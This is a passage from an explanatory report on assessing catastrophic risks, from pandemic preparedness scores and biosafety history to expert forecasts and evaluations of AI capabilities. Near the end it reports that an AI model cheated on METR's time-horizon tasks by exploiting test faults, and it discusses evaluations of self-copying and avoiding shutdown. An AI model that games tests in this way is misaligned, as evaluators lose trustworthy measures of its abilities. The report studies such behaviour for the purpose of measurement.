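In defence of both scores, Bollyky and colleagues said that the designers had built them to find gaps, not to predict outcomes. That is fair to the JEE, whose main product is a list of things to fix. It is less convincing for the GHS Index, which ranks countries, because readers will take a higher rank to mean a safer country. The index's project team accepted the challenge and studied whether the 2019 edition had contained the right information.

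### A test that can be reused

The dispute lasted for years partly because nobody had said beforehand what result would count against the scores. A better test has four steps.

1. State the prediction. It should name the outcome, the period and the size of the expected effect. For example: "Among countries of similar income and age, a score 10 points higher will go with at least 10 per cent fewer excess deaths in the first two years of a pandemic."
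2. Wait for an event, and choose the data source and the closing date before it comes. Otherwise supporters can pick July 2021 and critics July 2020.
3. Adjust for confounders, which are things that affect both the score and the outcome, such as wealth. Don't adjust for the means by which preparedness is supposed to work. If prepared countries lose fewer people because they vaccinate faster, a comparison of countries with equal vaccination rates will hide the benefit.
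4. Publish the miss as prominently as a hit, and say what will change in the next edition.

One pandemic is a weak test of a preparedness score, even with data from 183 countries, because they all faced the same virus. A score that failed to predict how countries fared against COVID-19 might do better for a disease that laboratories can contain early. That argument is more credible if the score's designers say which diseases they mean before the next one appears.

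### Britain's single scenario

A national risk register ranks dangers within one country. For each danger in the British register, officials write a "reasonable worst case", the worst version they consider plausible after excluding highly unlikely ones. They estimate how likely that scenario is and how much harm it would do, then place it on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. This lets ministers compare different dangers, such as a flood and a terrorist attack, on one page.

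The grid can show only one scenario for each risk. The register published in 2017 treated pandemic influenza and other emerging infectious diseases as separate risks. In its influenza scenario, up to half the population fell ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 people died. Its scenario for an emerging disease had up to 100 deaths. COVID-19 was an emerging disease, but more than 235,000 people in the United Kingdom had died with it by the end of 2023, which is well within the range given for influenza.

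The UK COVID-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, published in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's plan, written in 2011 for influenza, focused more on coping with illness and death than on stopping the spread. Planners had therefore given little thought to mass testing, large-scale contact tracing or lockdowns. The inquiry's chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, recommended that assessors consider a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on a single reasonable worst case. She also called for a national pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness.

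Influenza was a reasonable choice of leading scenario. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that it topped the register from 2008 to 2020, and it had caused every pandemic of respiratory disease in the previous hundred years. The mistake was to treat it as representative of all the other scenarios. The paper notes that the preparations did not allow for people who spread the virus without symptoms. A planner can guard against this mistake by varying one assumption at a time, for example by supposing that the incubation period is twice as long, that no drug works, or that most carriers feel well. A measure that helps in nearly all of these cases is worth having even if nobody can say which will occur.

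The government has moved some way towards this. Its Resilience Action Plan of July 2025 added a National Capabilities Assessment, which examines what the state could do in an emergency, whatever the cause. Mengesha and colleagues reported that the 2026 round covered all 23 national response capabilities, and that for the first time a separate team tried to find faults in it. In autumn 2025 the government also rehearsed a pandemic in a national exercise called Pegasus. An exercise is a weaker test than a real outbreak because officials write the scenario, but they can repeat it every few years.

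The register still ranks risks by likelihood and impact. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment behind it leaves out emerging risks that lie more than two years ahead or that officials judge less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. They want governments to plan by capability instead, which gives them a reason to stress the register's faults. But a two-year limit is poorly suited to dangers that take longer than that to prepare for.

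### America's six hazards

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which the US Congress passed in December 2022, required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. They gave the work to a research centre that RAND, a non-profit research organisation, runs for the Department of Homeland Security. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) published the result as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*.

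A separate team took each hazard and gave a likelihood where it could.

| Hazard | What the team could quantify | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | One supereruption in about 15,000 years | Geological record, with gaps |
| Asteroid or comet | One object about 300 m across in 100,000 years; one about 3 km across in 10 million | Geological record and telescopes |
| Climate change | Less than a 1 per cent chance of warming above 4 °C | Good near-term predictions, weaker for later decades |
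| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century from negligible to over 80 per cent | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Pandemic | No overall probability | Strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase; little on laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |
| Artificial intelligence | No probability | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Over the Act's 30-year period, the risk comes to about 1 in 500 for a supervolcano and about 1 in 330,000 for a 3 km asteroid. Both hazards have a record of past events going back millions of years, and Willis and colleagues expected their risk to stay level or fall. They thought the other four risks were increasing because of human activity, though for AI they could not say by how much. The assessment's estimates are therefore most exact for the hazards that are changing least. That isn't the teams' fault,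 but a reader who gave priority to the hazards with the firmest numbers would put volcanoes ahead of the risks that are increasing.

The report's approach has an advantage over the British grid because it states the quality of the evidence next to each likelihood and omits the number where it would have been a guess. Officials using a grid have to place every danger somewhere on it, and readers can't tell which placements are guesses and which are measurements.

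Willis and colleagues recommended that the United States and other countries use comprehensive assessments to manage these risks, fund research to reduce the uncertainty, write plans where the evidence is good enough, cooperate more across borders, and adapt their planning where the uncertainty can't be resolved. As the summary lists them, none of the five recommendations names an agency, a budget or a deadline, so it is hard to show whether the government has carried one out. The United States has since moved away from cooperating on pandemics, announcing in January 2025 that it would leave WHO.

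### Proposals to assess pandemic risk itself

Neither the preparedness scores nor the American report gives a government a regular estimate of how likely a severe pandemic is and whether that likelihood is rising. Several groups now want a standing scientific body to provide one. In May 2025 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO's director-general had set up to review the response to COVID-19, held a meeting in Geneva with the French government. Around 20 people from governments, international organisations, universities and charities took part. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *Advancing the Global Agenda for Pandemic Risk Assessment* (2025) lists what such a body might do:

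- estimate how often large outbreaks will occur and what they would cost in lives and money;
- work out how causes such as warming or the loss of natural habitats change that frequency;
- prepare scenarios as the risks change;
- model how much different policies would help.

The participants disagreed more about what form the body should take than about its purpose. Governments would be more likely to trust a body modelled on the IPCC because they would be members. But they would have to compromise over how to run it, and it is unclear whether enough of them want one. Independent scientists could move faster, as they do in the Lancet Countdown, a yearly academic report on climate and health, but governments are less involved in that report. Funding is scarce for either option. The IPCC's secretariat costs about $6.7 million a year, and the work scientists and governments contribute costs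 far more.

The United Nations Foundation, a charity that supports the UN's work, and the US National Academy of Medicine lead a related project. Their brief, *Pandemic Risk Assessment*, rules out predicting when or where the next pandemic will start. It says the assessment would complement the JEE, which measures a country's capacities, by measuring the risks the country faces. The project held a workshop in Rio de Janeiro in 2024 and further meetings in Washington in 2025, and is now testing possible layouts for a future assessment.

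The proposals show why a shared definition has to come first. The Geneva report calls it factually incorrect to describe a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 as a once-in-a-century event, noting that a major outbreak has emerged every five or six years over the past 25. But its list includes Ebola and mpox, which killed far fewer people than COVID-19, and HIV, which doctors first recognised in 1981, before that period. The claim may still be right, but it needs evidence of how often pandemics as large as COVID-19 occur.

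A standing body would be easier to check if it also forecast smaller events. If each year it published the probability of, say, an outbreak that kills more than 1,000 people in at least three countries, outsiders could score its forecasts within a decade or two. Repeated misses would be a reason to doubt its estimates for a severe pandemic, though good results would not prove those estimates right.

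Some existing monitors are about to close. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which reports on the world's readiness for health emergencies, is due to finish its work by the end of 2026. The secretariat that tracks progress towards having vaccines, tests and treatments within 100 days of a new threat is expected to close in early 2027.

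## Estimating a risk that has no accident record

RAND's analysts gave no probability for a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence and had little to say about engineered pathogens, because they had no data from any such disaster. Biologists had the same problem in the 1970s, when they learned to move genes between species. They had no accidents to count and knew too little about what might go wrong to build an event tree. They began with precautions based on judgement, then ran experiments to find out whether those precautions were necessary.

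### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different organisms. Around 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to link DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. The obvious host for the combined DNA was *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut, and some of his colleagues feared that the bacterium might spread cancer genes from person to person. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes an evening that year at a summer school in Sicily, where about eighty people argued over the hazards until midnight.

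In July 1974, Berg and other prominent biologists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to stop two types of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one type gave bacteria a resistance gene that their species lacked. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another. The halt was voluntary, and researchers appear to have kept to it.

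Nobody could learn from the halt how large the danger was. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant in the debate, asked how anyone could find out "without taking a minimum of risk" (quoted in Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). With many technologies, researchers can study a product safely before anyone uses it. *Trust in Science* explains that this was harder with recombinant DNA because the research itself required live microbes, which can escape, multiply and spread.

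About 150 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they agreed that researchers should build containment into the design of every experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

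| Judged risk | Kind of experiment | Typical containment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards well understood and expected to be very small | Lab coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms, but no sign that they would be more harmful or behave differently in nature | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes airborne droplets |
| Moderate | A real chance of creating something harmful | Air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards, plus weakened bacteria |
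| High | Harm to workers or the public could be severe | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, plus weakened bacteria that have passed strict tests |

The participants considered some experiments too dangerous to do at all with the containment they had, including copying genes from highly dangerous pathogens.

The weakened bacteria were a form of biological containment. If a bacterium can't live outside the laboratory, a spill matters much less, so biological and physical barriers reinforce each other. When the meeting ended, nobody had made a suitable strain. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama spent much of the next year engineering one that needed chemicals it would not find in the human gut.

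The levels were rankings based on judgement, without probabilities. Sydney Brenner, one of Asilomar's organisers, later devised a more explicit method, which Britain adopted. Assessors estimated the chances that an escaped organism would establish itself in a person, that the inserted gene would work there, and that its product would do harm, then multiplied the three. If the chances were one in a million, one in a thousand and one in ten, the result would be one in 10 billion. The inputs were rough guesses in powers of ten, but critics could see which guess to dispute and which experiment would improve it.

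### Testing the fears and relaxing the rules

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar scheme into stricter guidelines in 1976. By then, researchers had begun to test the fears one at a time. British volunteers had swallowed large doses of *E. coli* K-12, the strain most laboratories used, and it disappeared from their bodies within days. NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave them to mice. The live bacteria did not infect the mice, and even when the researchers injected the recombinant DNA directly, it was far less infectious than the virus. In 1977 biologists found that most animal genes contain stretches that bacteria can't edit out, so a randomly inserted animal gene was unlikely to work in them.

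NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA research from 1979, and by the early 1980s researchers could do most of the work in ordinary laboratories. Nobody could have known in 1974 that the alarm was unnecessary, although the later relaxation is often cited as proof that it was. The delay was short, and NIH could lower a containment level more easily than it could have recovered an escaped organism. The safety tests covered weakened strains and particular genes, so they did not show that every engineered microbe would be harmless.

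Most of the people who assessed the danger also wanted to do the research. According to *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia article, part of their aim was to let the science govern itself. Berg warned them that recommendations that looked self-serving might lead others to impose standards, and advised, "We must start high and work down." Their interest in avoiding regulation therefore pushed the first estimates up, whereas the AEC's interest in nuclear power might be expected to push estimates down. Scientists still decided when to stop and when to start again, which Senator Edward Kennedy criticised at the time. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of residents to review it. The residents let it go ahead with extra safeguards, which suggests that a panel of outsiders would not necessarily have forbidden the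 research.

The organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, because four days were barely enough to agree on laboratory safety. But the omission left a gap in the risk assessment. Containment is designed for accidents and offers no protection against a government that wants the organism to spread. In the same decade, the Soviet Union began a secret weapons programme that used the new methods to make disease bacteria resistant to antibiotics, work similar to the first type of experiment in Berg's letter.

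### Viruses made more dangerous on purpose

In 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin separately altered H5N1 bird influenza so that it passed through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which mutations to look for in nature, to help prevent a pandemic. Critics feared that an infected laboratory worker could start one, and tried to calculate how likely that was.

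In 2014, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, estimated from the record of American high-containment laboratories that about two accidental infections occur in every 1,000 laboratory-years. They assumed a 5 to 60 per cent chance that one infected worker would set off widespread transmission. Multiplying the two gave a chance of roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 that a laboratory working with an altered virus would start a pandemic in a given year. They put the expected toll at between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The range was wide mainly because they did not know whether the virus would kill 1 per cent of the people it infected or closer to 60 per cent.

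Fouchier replied in 2015 that his laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. That rate is at least 3 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure.

Lipsitch and Inglesby used an average across laboratories, while Fouchier argued that an average was a poor guide to his own facility, which had extra containment, vaccinated staff, and drugs and isolation ready for anyone exposed. He credited each safeguard with reducing the risk further. As with reactors, multiplying such reductions is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Drugs and isolation can fail together, because a worker who doesn't notice an exposure gets neither. The two sides also disagreed about how readily a virus that spreads between ferrets would spread between people.

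A clean record could not settle the argument, because even at the highest of these figures, 300 laboratory-years would probably pass without a pandemic.

After accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, the US government stopped paying for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. NIH then commissioned a risk and benefit assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which delivered it in 2016. Gryphon found the data on human error in laboratories too poor to estimate absolute risk reliably, so it mainly estimated relative risk, meaning how much worse an accident with an altered virus would be than the same accident with a natural one. If both viruses are equally likely to escape, that likelihood cancels out of the comparison, so the assessors don't need to know it.

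Gryphon concluded that only a small share of the experiments added much to the risk, mainly those that made a virus spread more easily, cause more severe disease or evade existing immunity. A federal advisory board recommended extra review for this subset, and funding resumed in December 2017 under a new procedure. The assessment identified which experiments needed closer review, but it did not establish whether the most dangerous ones were worth their risk, because that depends on the absolute chance of an accident. In May 2025 a presidential order again halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and required officials to write a new policy.

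Funders can also screen proposals without a numerical estimate. Under NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*, they first check whether a project involves a known pandemic pathogen, would make an organism more harmful, or uses an organism whose potential for harm is unknown. Any such project should go ahead only if the applicants can show that they will work safely, that they have minimised the remaining risk, that a substantial public health benefit is likely soon, and that no safer research could achieve the same end. The last condition is the most useful because reviewers can often compare two experiments even when they can't estimate the danger of either.

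### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Life uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. Chemists can make some of the opposite forms, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. There is no bacterium built entirely from these opposite forms.

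In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should build a mirror bacterium, a cell made from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. They also published a technical report of about 300 pages explaining why. Immune systems recognise and destroy microbes partly with molecules that fit only the usual forms, so a mirror bacterium might grow in people, animals and plants with little resistance. Viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect it either. The group thought that building one would take at least a decade and large technical advances. They asked funders not to support attempts, but to keep supporting work on mirror-image molecules that did not lead to a living cell.

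Some scientists objected that such a bacterium would starve, since most food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. The report answered that some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and that engineers could modify the cell to use others. Some critics also thought the immune system might cope better than the report assumed, and others worried that rules for an organism decades away would discourage useful chemistry.

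Researchers can't answer these objections by testing the whole organism, as biologists did with *E. coli* K-12, because someone would first have to make it. They can test parts of the argument, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror-image proteins or growing ordinary bacteria only on nutrients that have no handedness. The warning would be much weaker if they found that mirror bacteria would starve.

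So far, scientists and institutions have acted on the argument without an estimate of the probability of harm. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the 38, gave up her publicly funded work towards a mirror cell. Participants at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 spoke out against creating mirror life, and later that year UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Such restraint is relatively easy while nobody is close to success and chemists can make mirror-image drugs without a living cell, but it would be harder if the organism already had paying customers.

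### Asking specialists for a probability

When assessors can't get a number from records or experiments, they can ask specialists to estimate one. Expert elicitation is a structured way of doing this. Versions differ, but a careful one goes roughly as follows.

1. The organisers write a question with a definite answer. "Will AI cause a disaster?" won't do. They have to state the harm, its size, the closing date and what would count as AI causing it.
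2. They choose the experts by a rule that they publish, and record who declined.
3. They give everyone the same summary of the evidence and some practice with probabilities.
4. Each expert answers alone, with a range as well as a best guess, and writes down reasons. Answering alone stops the most senior person from setting the figure for everybody.
5. The experts see one another's answers and reasons, usually without names, and may revise their own.
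6. The organisers combine the answers and publish the spread.

Some organisers also ask test questions to which they already know the answers. If an expert gives ranges meant to have a 90 per cent chance of containing the true answer, about nine in ten of those ranges should contain it. The organisers can then give more weight to experts who pass this test.

How organisers combine experts' answers can matter as much as which experts they ask. Suppose five experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 30 per cent. The median, or middle answer, is 1 per cent, while the mean is 7.2 per cent, mostly because of the last expert's estimate. Both are valid summaries, but a reader who compares one panel's median with another's mean may see a disagreement that comes only from the different calculations.

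### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, asked 169 people to estimate risks to humanity. About half were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The rest were "superforecasters", who had done well in earlier contests to predict events a year or two ahead.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the participants forecast first alone, then in groups of their own kind, and then in mixed groups. The organisers offered money for persuasive arguments and accurate forecasts. For distant questions, they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would answer, because nobody can collect a prize after human extinction.

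Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament* reports that the tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 survivors. The overall medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

| Event by 2100 | Median specialist | Median superforecaster |
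|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views. It suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because no result would soon prove them wrong.

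Poor debate may explain part of this. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote on the online forum LessWrong that the organisers had spread everyone's attention over too many of the 59 questions. He had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with a smaller group and AI risk as the only subject. It brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about the risk for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The institute reported that both groups could summarise the other's arguments well by the end. But the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 only rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per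 cent, and the concerned group's only fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Several people who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers had started to pay attention after the release of GPT-4, which was unrelated to the debate.

More of the disagreement was about timing than the figures for 2100 suggest. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group began by observing that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others. No forecast for 2030 could settle that difference. One of the best questions the participants examined was whether an outside evaluator would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. They expected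 the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

People may not need to agree on a risk's probability to decide what to do about it. One sceptic wrote that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25 per cent chance, since both were far too high. That is right for cheap precautions, but the decision to take an expensive one, such as halting a profitable technology, could depend on which estimate is correct.

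### The Delphi study of 2026

In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously over repeated rounds and see the group's answers before revising their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used it with 272 experts from 37 countries in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Their list of 24 AI risks, ranging from discrimination to weapons, came from a catalogue at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

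The experts answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November; 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Giving the top level 15 points meant estimating a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and again assuming that both would make practical, cost-effective efforts.

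Without new safeguards, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. AI systems with dangerous capabilities had the highest probability, at 21.5 per cent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0 per cent. With practical safeguards, both fell to about 12 per cent. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent, and all 24 remained at 5 per cent or more.

Much of the gap between these figures and the tournament's far lower ones comes from how each defined a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted any event causing more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. The tournament counted only events that killed some 800 million people, and the researchers note that such tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only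 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. The study also reported means, which a few very worried experts can raise, while the tournament reported medians.

The categories also overlap, since an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under either of the top two. Saeri and colleagues warned against combining the separate estimates, because they never asked for a combined probability and the outcomes are probably linked. Treating 18 risks with a 10 per cent chance each as independent, for example, would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe.

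The researchers acknowledged faults in the scale. The "severe" category for financial losses ended at $10 billion and the "catastrophic" category began at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fit neither. Experts may also have pictured different kinds of harm when they gave the same number. The rankings and the effect of safeguards are probably more informative than the percentages, though small differences in either mean little. For example, the five highest average severity scores were all between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5.

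### Choosing a panel

It is unclear how well the participants in either project represented experts in general. In the tournament, 42 per cent of the specialists had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Many of the Delphi study's experts were invited, while others volunteered. Of the 826 people invited by email or nominated by colleagues, 163 completed the survey. If those 163 gave a risk 20 per cent on average and the other 663 would have given it 5 per cent, the average for all 826 would be about 8 per cent. Nobody knows what the people who did not finish thought, so the true effect could be smaller or in the opposite direction.

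Estimates of risk can depend on who counts as an expert. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Understanding the arguments may make people worry more, or people who already worry may be more likely to study them. Either way, a panel of safety specialists would report a higher risk than a panel of machine-learning engineers. The Delphi study required participants to have at least two years in a relevant job or three contributions to research on AI risk and governance, and it asked them to rate only the risks they knew. These rules made the raters better informed about each risk but probably also selected people who took it seriously.

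Organisers can reduce the problem by drawing names at random from a list that others can inspect, such as the authors at a conference, and by publishing results separately for each profession. They can also word the question in more than one way. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction, the median answer was 5 per cent under one wording and 1 in 15 million under another, which used odds and gave examples of rare events. Specialists are probably less easily swayed, but the tournament didn't test this.

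### Why agreement is not accuracy

A panel can also agree on a wrong answer. Experts who read the same papers make the same mistakes, and in later rounds some will move towards the group's answer only because it is the group's answer. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but not an error most of the panel shares.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 forecasts could be checked against outcomes, counting separate dates and parts of questions as separate forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the median forecast was clearly more accurate than the typical individual's. Yet both groups underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which the specialists had given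 a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Both groups overestimated progress on clean hydrogen, which they expected to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

Across all 38 forecasts, the specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change. Accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about long-term risks than inaccurate ones. So a government can't yet use the short-term record to decide whether 3 per cent or 0.38 per cent is the better estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. More of the tournament's forecasts can be scored in 2030. Until then, assessors can learn more by testing what AI systems can do. Both camps in the 2023 debate said this kind of evidence would change their minds.

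## Measuring the risk of advanced AI

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do a particular task, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software or correcting a laboratory procedure. Anyone with access to the system can run one and see the result, whereas forecasters can argue about AI for months without changing one another's minds. The evaluation doesn't measure how many people will try to misuse the ability, whether they would have managed without it, or how well their targets can defend themselves, so assessors have to infer these. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 specialists, describes capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves.

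### From a test to a release

Developers usually test a new model for dangerous abilities, compare the results with a threshold in their own safety framework, judge whether their safeguards are strong enough for a model at that level, and then decide whether to release it. OpenAI, for example, reported that before making GPT-5.6 generally available, it had put the models and their safeguards through its most extensive testing yet, using both people and automated attacks.

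Each step relies on an assumption that the previous step cannot establish. A threshold is useful only if the test score reflects what the model could do outside the test. A judgement on safeguards assumes that testers tried the kinds of attack real users will try. The release decision also depends on commercial benefits and competitors' plans, so it is part of risk management.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 developers made voluntary commitments on AI safety, and companies have since published frameworks with their own thresholds. Anthropic uses "AI Safety Levels", OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" levels, and Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels" (Mengesha, 2026, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*). These levels don't correspond to one another. For AI that speeds up AI research, Anthropic sets its threshold at the point where its systems let it make two years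 of progress in one (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets the Critical level at fully automated research. One sign of that would be producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. A company that doubled its pace would reach Anthropic's threshold but be well short of OpenAI's Critical level.

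An AI threshold can also depend on what competitors do, unlike the asteroid thresholds, which depend only on the asteroid. Mengesha notes that Anthropic allows itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards.

Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

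METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, at least on well-defined tasks. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. Test scores alone gave an estimate of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Both ranges include 2, so neither can establish whether Anthropic is above or below a threshold set at that level.

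The cause of the speed-up is harder to establish than its size. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build the models, did not explain it. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, though Infobae noted that METR considered this figure very uncertain. In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

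A model can also cross an early warning threshold without being dangerous, since the warning is meant to come before the danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had crossed its early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risks from them were low. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much. He promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its own policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

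### One model, three time horizons

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. Its staff give an AI model software tasks and compare the results with how long skilled people need for the same tasks. They then fit a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may need only minutes.

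In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. The measured horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
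|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

At 40 hours a week, these horizons correspond to about a day and a half, nearly two weeks and nearly seven weeks of work. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

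A made-up example shows how one set of runs can give such different results. A model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Counting the cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30 per cent and a horizon shorter than 16 hours. Counting it as success gives a rate of 70 per cent and a horizon longer than 16 hours. Excluding the four disputed tasks gives a rate of 50 per cent and a horizon of exactly 16 hours.

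Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do a task it might have solved honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so excluding those attempts leaves the estimate with almost no upper limit. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

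The measurement would have been difficult even if the model had never cheated, because METR was running out of hard tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more. If a model solves nearly everything, testers can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025, and the upper end of the interval was less than five times the lower. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later, was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, a thirteenfold range.

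METR nevertheless reached a conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The inference is reasonable, but the trend is the weaker part of it, because a trend indicates what to expect from a typical new model and testing is partly meant to catch atypical ones.

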